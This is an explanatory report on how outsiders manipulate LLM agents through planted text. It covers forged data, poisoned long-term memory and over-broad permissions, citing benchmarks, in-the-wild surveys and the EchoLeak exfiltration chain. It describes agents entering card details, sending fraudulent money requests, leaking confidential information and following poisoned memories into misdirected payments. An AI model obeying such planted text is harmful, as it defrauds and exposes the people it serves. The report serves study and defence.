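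The researchers built 90 such cases in three simulated settings: a company's office, a software project and an online marketplace. The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only in the places that role normally controls and does not know exactly what the user will ask. Within each case, the researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome fixed and changed only the reason given for that outcome in the planted text. This produced 1,343 attacks that used a single type of reason and 90 that combined several. They tested each attack once on each of five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

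The average success rate without a defence was 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows how this rate varied with the type of reason, and the rate when a detector tried to remove manipulative text before the agent read it.

| What the planted text targets | In the refund case | No defence | With detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A demand for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
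| The rule for deciding | A policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A warning that a lower refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | A claim that the system cannot process a lower sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded sum leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | A false statement of the authorised sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |
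| Several of these at once | A combination | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Without a defence, getting the agent to misread a record was the least successful approach. With the detector, it succeeded about four times as often as a direct demand. In the two models the researchers examined closely, the detector completely removed 78 to 85% of the demands but only 26 to 34% of the attacks on records and facts. Rewording the attacks did not close this gap. A developer who tested the detector only on demands would measure a 2.4% success rate for attacks and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

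Restricting the agent's tools helped even less. A defence that checks each tool call against a policy written for the task left the average at 15.4%. An agent that settles refunds must be able to issue them, and these attacks changed the refund amount, which the agent has to look up during the task.

A second analysis looked at how GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the planted text. The attacks succeeded about equally often against both, but Sonnet openly resisted in 44.3% of runs and GLM-5 in only 25.1%. In most of GLM-5's other runs, there was no sign that the text had any effect at all. When either model did resist, it cited the source named by the user in about 99% of cases. (Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned these labels.)

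The user's guidance therefore seems to matter a great deal, but most real requests do not include it. An office manager, for example, is unlikely to tell the agent that the supplier ledger overrides the invoice. The benchmark is probably easier for the agent than ordinary work for this reason. It is also easier for the attacker in one respect, because the researchers paired every attack with a task that leads the agent to the targeted decision, while a real attacker cannot be sure the agent will face that decision.

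The guidance may also help explain why these attacks succeeded less often than the forged-data attacks in AgentDojo, which had a 49.1% success rate. In the refund case, the agent could look up the right amount and had been told where to find it. But an attack that forges the sender field corrupts the information the agent would use to check. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so the size of the difference is not meaningful.

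### Which sources carry more weight

Guo and colleagues found that the same planted instruction worked more often in some files than in others. Two other studies suggest that a website's reputation and a sender's identity also matter.

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The researchers built a website for an invented refrigerator, with a form asking for credit card details, and wrote Reddit posts that linked to the site. They then gave the agent a card number and a shopping task. The agent entered the card details in 10 of 10 trials when it came to the site through a Reddit post, but in 0 of 10 when the researchers gave it the link directly.

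Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the trust that agents place in established platforms. Ten trials per condition are enough to rule out luck when the gap is this wide, but the two conditions differed in more than the platform. The Reddit post also contained text, absent from the direct link, telling the agent to complete the user's request on the linked site. The agent may have responded to Reddit's reputation, to the extra text or to both. Posting the same text on an unknown website would have separated the two effects.

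The same route worked for other goals. In 10 of 10 trials, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a site that the researchers had made to look suspicious. In another 10 of 10, it used the user's email account to send the user's parent a fraudulent request for money or card details. All of these trials began with the agent already on the planted post, so they don't measure how often an agent would find one. The researchers chose an obscure product and avoided busy pages so that they wouldn't disrupt real communities.

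A planted document can also include text that presents it as the best option. Li and colleagues added one false document to a database of more than 10,000 chemical recipes, describing its method as the most efficient way to make a particular chemical. When they asked PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific documents, for the best method, it retrieved the false document in all 100 trials, even though several genuine recipes for the same chemical were available.

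These tests date from early 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. Its 120 cases covered five professions, and the planted text arrived in a skill file (a file of working instructions that the agent treats as standard procedure), an email from a seemingly trusted sender, or a web page. Each case was a conversation of up to 64 turns, and the agent did more than 40 turns of normal work before it met the planted text. The researchers ran each case three times, took the majority result, and counted an attack as successful only when the agent completed the harmful action.

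| Model running OpenClaw | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

For every model, the rate is highest for skill files, then email, then web pages. Wei and colleagues report averages of 69.4% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. Those averages count Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times, because they include its results on two other agent frameworks. For the five models on OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5%, 60.5% and 43.0%.

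The order changed when the model ran on other frameworks, however. On Nanobot, a lighter framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to email (62.5%), followed by skill files (50.0%) and web pages (33.3%). On NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with tighter controls, email and skill files tied at 58.3%. These percentages are consistent with 24 cases per channel, compared with 40 on OpenClaw, so the choice of cases may explain some of the change.

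The researchers also developed the attacks for each channel separately, revising them until they resembled ordinary work material. The table therefore reflects both how well they wrote each kind of attack and how much weight the agent gave the channel. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the same text everywhere.

This revision may also explain why GPT-5.1 completed 75% of the harmful actions overall, while its successor, GPT-5.2, followed only 0.2% of the planted orders in AgentDojo. One model update is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Wei and colleagues wrote new attacks that blended into the task, and some contained no order.

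The sender's apparent identity mattered too. In eight cases where the attacker wanted confidential details, each workspace contained five marked pieces of information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 when the workspace referred to colleagues by name and the planted email used one of those names as its sender. It leaked 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the attack unchanged. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent gives more weight to a sender whose name it can match to a known colleague. But a matching name is weak evidence of who sent an email, since the July 2026 paper showed that an attacker can forge the sender an agent sees.

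In one case, the agent gave out the information after a request from the company's treasurer but not after one from its more senior chief financial officer. The researchers attribute this to how plausible it is for a particular person to make a particular request. That would make sense, but it rests on a single comparison. In another case, the agent ran a tampered script without inspecting it when the script replaced an existing file, but inspected and refused to run an equivalent script that appeared as a new file.

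Wording also mattered. Wei and colleagues compared three false alerts on a web dashboard, all styled the same way and aimed at the same kind of data. Two told the agent to update a record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked both against other sources and refused, although it repeated the false value in one of its warnings. The third alert only stated that two values did not match, and the agent accepted it and included it in a report to a company vice-president. Three alerts with different contents can't establish a rule, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in many more runs. When the models in their benchmark resisted, they were most likely to call the text manipulative if it targeted the goal, and least likely if it misstated a fact or the meaning of a record.

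Longer conversations also helped the attacker. In eight financial cases, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.0% at 10 turns to 77.5% at 64, with little change after 40. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 75.0% to 95.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the agent absorbs the team's habits and relationships over time and becomes more likely to follow material that fits them. If so, a short test would underestimate the risk to an assistant that works all day in the same context.

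### How common is this outside laboratories?

People are planting instructions for AI systems on the open web, but the published surveys do not show that these have caused serious harm. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages each, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Google used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

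Many of the genuine ones were harmless too. Some were pranks, such as hidden text asking an AI assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI systems away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several that tried to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. It considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Attackers did not appear to be using the more advanced methods researchers had published.

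The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no totals, so this could be an increase from a very small number. The search also left out most social media, which Common Crawl does not collect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that Common Crawl can also miss servers that no other page links to. Its researchers therefore added 3,346 page snapshots from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers. Each snapshot matched at least one sign of prompt injection, but a match still needs checking before it counts as an attack.

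Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also published in April 2026, by the security company Forcepoint, describes ten examples from live websites. Two are meant to make an agent send money, in one case $5,000. One is meant to make it delete files, one to make it reveal a secret key, and one to direct it to a site's administration page. The other five promote a website or its author, make a chatbot refuse to answer, or insert irrelevant text into its output.

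Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon and suspects organised tools behind some of the examples. But several of the sites could be hacking exercises or jokes. The request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Another example is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover but may be accurate. One is a request for a poem about corn. The payment instructions are harder to explain as jokes, but Sewani does not identify an agent that followed them or anyone who lost money.

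The clearest sign of criminal intent comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. The team found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructed any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. *ClawSafety* cites this as the first confirmed real-world incident of indirect prompt injection, but Unit 42 confirmed only that somebody planted the text. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an advertisement checker in use, and it rated the severity of its findings by the attackers' intent because it could rarely see the outcome.

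| Source | What it found | Evidence of completed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pranks, promotion and some malicious instructions in Common Crawl | None reported |
| Sewani | Ten planted instructions on live websites, two of them seeking payments | None reported |
| Unit 42 | A scam page with hidden text aimed at AI advertisement checkers | No confirmed success against a checker in use |

Researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a crafted email extract internal files through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft patched it. The Hacker News found no reports of real-world abuse of EchoLeak, and no public report of anyone using agent data injection outside research.

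The lack of reports is weaker evidence of absence for agent data injection than for planted orders. Google and Forcepoint both searched for telltale phrases, which a forged fact need not contain. An altered account number looks like any other, and it would most likely appear in emails and private documents, which are not in a public web archive. A firm that lost money this way might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, without noting whether a clerk or an agent made the payment.

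## What happens when an agent remembers poisoned data?

Memory poisoning puts false or hostile content into an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. The attack works only if the agent saves the content, retrieves it during a relevant task and then acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that success at one of these stages does not guarantee success overall. Many published figures measure only one stage, so they can make an attack look more effective than it is.

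### From a web page to a payment

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as a store with two functions. One saves part of the context as an entry, and the other returns some of the entries in response to a new request. Many systems choose entries by similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system returns the few entries whose lists are closest to the request's.

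Dash and colleagues identify four ways an agent comes to save something, which they call write channels. The agent may read a text containing an explicit instruction to remember a fact, or it may have standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful. It may also condense the conversation into notes when the context fills up or the session ends. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

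Suppose the office manager asks the assistant when the paper supplier closes for the holidays. The assistant opens a trade directory that anyone can edit, where a thief has added false bank details for the supplier. The assistant answers the question correctly and, at the end of the session, summarises what it read in a few notes, one of which gives the supplier's "new" account number. The note leaves out the directory's web address because the assistant was summarising facts about the supplier, not recording its sources.

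Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives with the correct account number. The memory system looks for entries related to paying the paper supplier, finds the note and adds it to the context. The model now has one account number from an outside email and another from what appear to be its own records. Preferring the records would normally be sensible, but here doing so sends the money to the thief.

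The assistant's note did not record where the information came from. Dash and colleagues observe that a model cannot reliably identify which source in a shared context a statement came from, and that prompts for condensing a conversation rarely include instructions to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Some agents give the saved text even more authority. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a stranger's claim can appear beside the developer's instructions.

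### Can an ordinary user poison a shared memory?

The best-known attack on agent memory, MINJA, requires no direct access to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps all users' past requests in one shared memory. The agent retrieves past requests similar to the current one and uses them as worked examples.

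In a hospital, the attacker might want the agent to answer questions about patient A from patient B's records. The attacker first asks about patient A and includes a false reason to look under patient B. The agent follows it and saves the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats such questions, shortening the false reason each time, while the agent keeps copying the reasoning from its saved examples. Eventually, the memory contains normal-looking questions about patient A, saved with reasoning that leads to patient B's records.

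Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now outdated. The attacker had 10 or 15 questions for each target. The agents produced and saved the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of these questions on average, and for more than 95% in every setting. The attack then succeeded on an average of 76.8% of the victims' questions. Success ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o, and exceeded 70% in only three of the six settings.

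Sunil, Sinha and colleagues objected in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these test conditions were idealised, because a system in use would already contain many genuine records. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent after adding six genuine records to its memory, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

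The two records about the patient probably matter most. Dong and colleagues had also put 30 or 50 harmless requests in the memory, but none mentioned the victim. The agent therefore had no correct example to compare with the false one, whereas a real hospital would have many.

But the objection rests on a narrow test. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one question and only two malicious requests per trial, and their agent compared requests by spelling instead of meaning. When they allowed four malicious requests and had the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the success rate for patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, but the rate stayed above 80% for medication questions and above 95% for shopping.

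Later work supports the objection to MINJA, but not the idea that a full memory is safe. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 genuine entries and tested three memory systems that keep only what seems important and rewrite it. MINJA succeeded in only 1 to 26% of cases, because these systems often dropped or split up the chain of reasoning it relies on. The paper's own attack planted a single entry in one exchange and succeeded in 77 to 95% of cases. It ties the harmful content to something that looks like a name, because memory systems tend to preserve names when they rewrite a conversation. In a comparison of models, it succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

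Those rates cover only requests that contain the attacker's trigger. The attacker must also get the trigger into a later request, for instance through a document that the user asks the agent to summarise. MINJA doesn't require this, but it does need a shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory blocks that attack, though an outsider can still get data into the memory through emails and web pages.

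### Which memory systems are easiest to poison?

Dash and colleagues found nine weaknesses that outsiders can exploit without talking to an agent, only by writing material that it reads. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or match statements to their sources. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't account for sources when the agent condenses the conversation. The other five are in the surrounding system. It saves facts without checking them, does the same with procedures, and mixes all sources in one context. Outsiders can also supply long texts to influence when the system condenses the conversation, and some agents keep refining a poisoned procedure because it appears to work.

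The researchers derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. They ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. MPBench measures how often the agent saves the planted content, and how often saved content affects its response to a related request in a new session. The "saved and used" columns below show the product of these two rates, which estimates how often one attempt succeeds at both steps.

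| What the planted text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Tells it to do so after a routine "yes" from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives condensing | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| States a false fact that fits the rules for saving | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
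| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Adds a harmful step to a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The false supplier record belongs in the fourth row. By this estimate, such an attack works more than 50 times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw, although both agents use the same model. HERMES saves to memory more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Dash and colleagues note that the behaviours that make HERMES vulnerable also help an agent with long tasks, so a developer cannot turn them off without losing that benefit. Their results come from one model, and for email, chat and web tasks they gave the agent the poisoned text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates could differ in ordinary use.

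In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra reported much higher rates for poisoned emails and calendar invitations. One of their examples resembles the supplier fraud: an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. They ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents saved the poisoned content about 98% of the time and, after retrieving it, acted on it about 60% of the time.

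The 98% mostly reflects that these agents tend to keep something from every interaction. The 60% is more informative, and it varied with the memory design. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, stores past attempts as examples to learn from, not as facts. Agents using it acted on the poisoned data in 28 to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Both studies tested the poison on a single later request. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested it over longer periods of work by joining tasks from AgentDojo into 155 series of sessions. The agent starts each session with a new context but keeps its memory. The attacker adds text only once, to one tool result. The table shows how often an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna pursued the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

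| Memory system | What it stores | Simple poison | Poison revised for the system | After about 50 ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
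| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

For the fourth column, another model had revised the poison using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs. The tasks in the last column also came from several fields instead of one, so the earlier conversations don't account for the whole drop. But Yang and colleagues ran the mixed tasks without those conversations too, and found that adding the conversations reduced the poison's effect in every system.

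Genuine memories compete with poisoned ones, as Sunil and colleagues argued, but how much this protects the agent depends on the system. This competition stopped the attack completely with Letta, but almost half of the runs with Memora were still affected. The Memora agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of its later tasks, but even a low rate gives the attacker many chances over a long run.

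Poison can also spread when an agent acts on a false entry and saves a record of what it did, because that record contains the false information too. With A-MEM and the revised poison, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one entry that had picked up the poison later. In the supplier case, the assistant might save a note that it had paid the invoice to the new account. That note would seem to confirm the original, and it would remain if the office manager deleted only the original.

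### Why checking single steps misses the attack

Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks, each a series of steps by an agent with memory. The colleague describes the study in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers tracked how each agent's behaviour developed, not only whether the attack succeeded. Slow drift and backdoor triggering could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

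In the supplier case, for example, someone checking the assistant's work step by step would see it read a trade directory, save a bank detail and, three weeks later, pay a genuine invoice using its records. Each step is ordinary. To see the error, the checker would have to connect the account number in the payment to a page that anyone can edit, which the assistant read in a different session.

An attacker can also choose what activates a poisoned memory. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one crafted email plants a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic, such as finance. Checking entries as the agent saves them does not solve this either. Yang and colleagues cite another paper called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which such filters admitted entries that became harmful only in combination with others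 or after a later trigger.

The Calgary attacks were simulations, so they show how a poisoned agent can escape notice, not how often this happens to agents in use.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Some companies already market themselves by trying to influence what assistants remember. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

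Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

These figures count attempts, whether or not they altered an assistant's memory. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It confirms no case of a customer following a planted recommendation. Still, this is better evidence of real use than we have for most memory attacks, because the companies clearly wanted a lasting effect.

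The method also makes it harder to track where memories come from. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the company's text as the visitor's own message, so a memory system that labels each entry with its source could record the advertisement as coming from the visitor.

### What the remedies cost

Here too, scanning incoming text for planted instructions works poorly against false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues tried the same method, it caught 85% of their forcefully worded messages but 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The alternative defences act on the memory itself.

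Recording provenance would let the system refuse to use the supplier note for payments, because the note would include the directory's address. But the system has to attach the source when the agent reads the material, since the model cannot reliably work it out later. A note that combines an email with a web page needs both sources. The cautious rule is to trust such a note no more than its less trustworthy source, but this would make much of what an office assistant learns unusable for important actions.

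According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a log of operations records that an agent retrieved something, but not what it retrieved or whether the agent used it. Investigators therefore can't identify the memory that caused an action from an ordinary log alone. They can instead repeat the task with one memory left out each time, but *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes a full rerun for every retrieved memory.

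A source label also achieves little if the rule for saving gives it too little weight. Torres and colleagues built a defence with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model gives each candidate memory scores from 0 to 1 for its usefulness (u), its reliability (r), how much its type resembles an instruction (t) and how trustworthy its origin is (o). The system saves the memory only if both of these conditions hold:

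0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4

t × (1 − o) < 0.6

Contact details have a t of 0.1 and facts have a t of 0, so both meet the second condition regardless of who supplied them. An essential item has a u of 1, so it meets the first condition even when its reliability is 0. The thief's account number would therefore pass as an essential fact even with the lowest possible scores for reliability and origin.

The strictest level checks the source and the potential for harm separately. With three of the models, it reduced the share of poisoned memories that agents saved to an average of 15%, but with Llama 3.1 8B they still saved 77%. Adding a second check at retrieval lowered the attack success rate to below 12%, or to 20% with Llama. For A-Mem, answer quality fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence needs extra model calls whenever the agent saves or retrieves something, and the researchers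 did not test it against adaptive attacks.

Sunil and colleagues had less success with a single trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, their defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including genuine ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 candidates, including 54 poisoned ones that all had perfect trust scores.

The agent can ask the user, who may know better, before it saves a memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes holding back a new memory that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. It would also give extra weight to payment instructions and bank details. The check for contradictions would catch the thief's account number if the genuine one was already in memory. Users would be interrupted more often, and the office manager may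 have to phone the supplier to give a useful answer. The prompt also has to show exactly what the agent would save and where it came from, because a user who gives a general "yes" may approve more than they intended.

Quarantine keeps a doubtful entry in storage but prevents the agent from acting on it until someone has checked it. This postpones the decision about the entry, but somebody has to work through the queue. If the supplier really has changed banks, the firm may pay late or send money to a closed account while the entry is waiting for review. The quarantine also has to cover anything the agent has derived from the doubtful entry, since poison can spread to other entries.

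Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. In MemoryDojo's mixed tasks, the poison's effect declined over later sessions in four of the five systems, but with Letta it stayed at around 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. An expiry date would help there, unless the agent had copied the poison into newer entries with later dates. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim uses the agent, which would leave no time for it to expire. Expiry also deletes genuine information, such as a supplier's bank details, which a firm wants to keep for years.

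For facts like these, it is safer not to rely on memory at all. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant believable memories that the agent would retrieve. The agent could also look up the true value with an authoritative tool, and it often gave the right answer despite retrieving poisoned memories. An office assistant could likewise look up account numbers in the firm's supplier ledger every time it makes a payment, as long as it cannot change the ledger based on its own notes.

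## Why does broad access make a deceived agent more dangerous?

Poisoned data can do harm only through actions the agent can take. A false account number in an assistant's memory costs the firm nothing if the assistant cannot make payments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model on a computer without a network connection cannot send data anywhere, even if someone has trained it to. But an ordinary model with too many permissions can do serious damage once an outsider steers it.

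### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that outsiders can trick into using its authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Hardy's team gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the output replaced the billing records.

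The compiler was acting with two authorities, its own and the customer's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because the operating system had identified the compiler correctly and the compiler did have permission.

Hardy also explains why the compiler could not just reject suspicious file names. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to the compiler's own. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have had to extend the ban to each new one. The code was correct when they wrote it and became unsafe only when the team widened the compiler's permissions. Similarly, an agent that has worked safely for months can become unsafe when its user connects one more account.

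Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

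The office assistant repeats the compiler's mistake in natural language. The payment service confirms that the request came from the firm's assistant, then sends the money to an account number that a thief wrote. In one respect the agent is a harder case, because its code has no place where a developer could attach the office manager's authority to one request and withhold it from another. The compiler's programmers knew which part of the code wrote the statistics and which part wrote the customer's output, but an agent's model generates every request from its whole context. If the model had to label each request with the person whose authority it used, the label would depend on the same text that the attacker had altered.

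Anyone who steers an agent can use all its permissions together. A thief may have no login for a firm's mailbox, browser or bank, but if the firm's assistant has access to all three, the thief could get it to find a contract in the mailbox and upload it to a website. The damage also depends on which agent reads the planted text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a hypothetical company that runs the same agent on laptops and in cloud administration. One planted email might lead some copies only to draft text and others to delete data. If the copies that delete data can also alter the backups, the company may be unable to recover.

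### The lethal trifecta

The three abilities that matter most for data theft are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An attacker cannot steer an agent that reads private files but nothing from outsiders. If an agent reads the web but has no private data, there is nothing to steal. An agent that reads both but has no way to send data out can mislead its user, but it cannot deliver the files to the attacker.

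A rough count shows how quickly the combinations grow. If an agent can reach *p* stores of private data, reads *u* channels that outsiders can write to, and has *o* ways to send data out, the number of possible routes for a theft is

p × u × o

An agent with access to three data stores, two channels through which poisoned data can enter, and two ways to send data out has 12 possible attack routes (3 × 2 × 2). Connecting one more app that can send messages raises this to 18. Many of these routes may not work in practice, but removing every store, every channel or every way out would eliminate them all.

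It is hard to stop an agent from sending data out, because almost any tool that contacts the internet can leak it. Willison notes that a tool can do so by loading an image or showing the user a link, since a web address can contain stolen text. A single connection can also let an agent read untrusted content, read private data and send data out. One GitHub connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, as well as private code, and could publish proposed changes. When researchers report such attacks on finished products, the vendor usually blocks the route the data took, but when users combine tools from different makers, no vendor is in charge of the combination.

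The office assistant from the invoice example has all three abilities. The table shows what happens to the two attacks on it if the firm removes one of these abilities.

| What the firm removes | Planted order to forward correspondence | Altered account number | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant sees only a folder of current invoices | Exposes the invoices, but not the correspondence | Still works | Comparing an invoice with earlier messages |
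| Untrusted content: the assistant reads only what employees write | Never reaches the assistant | Reaches it only if an employee copies the number | Automatic reading of invoices |
| The way out: the assistant cannot send mail or use the web | Fails | Still works, because the assistant can pay | Replies to suppliers and online research |

(Strictly speaking, a payment is also a small way out, because its reference field can hold text.)

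The altered invoice still works in two of the three cases because it needs only untrusted content and permission to pay. Willison's test is about data theft, so an agent can pass it and still lose the firm's money. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, also counts actions that change something, such as payments. Hardy's solution suggests a narrower permission, under which the assistant could pay only suppliers in the firm's ledger, rather than any account number it comes across.

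An agent's task often determines which of its abilities the user can remove. The UT Austin lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* gives the example of an agent reviewing a stranger's code. The agent has to read untrusted content to do that job, so the user has to hide the private data or cut the network connection instead. An agent that pays invoices also has to read untrusted content. The lecture also explains that theft deserves particular caution because disclosed data can't be made private again, while deleted files can be restored from a backup.

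### EchoLeak

EchoLeak combined all three abilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, a security research group, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The group's account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), explains that Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. An outsider with no access to Copilot could still add text to the mailbox it searched by emailing the user.

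Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the data in five steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions that the model will follow.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model writes an answer that includes an image, and the image's web address contains private data from the context.
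4. The employee's software tries to load the image as soon as it displays the answer.
5. That request carries the data to the attacker's server.

The employee clicks nothing. The attack got past Microsoft's safeguards at several points along this path.

The data left through the window that displayed Copilot's answers, so an administrator who reviewed only Copilot's tools would have missed this route. Nobody had given Copilot permission to send the data anywhere, and Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send email on its own. According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

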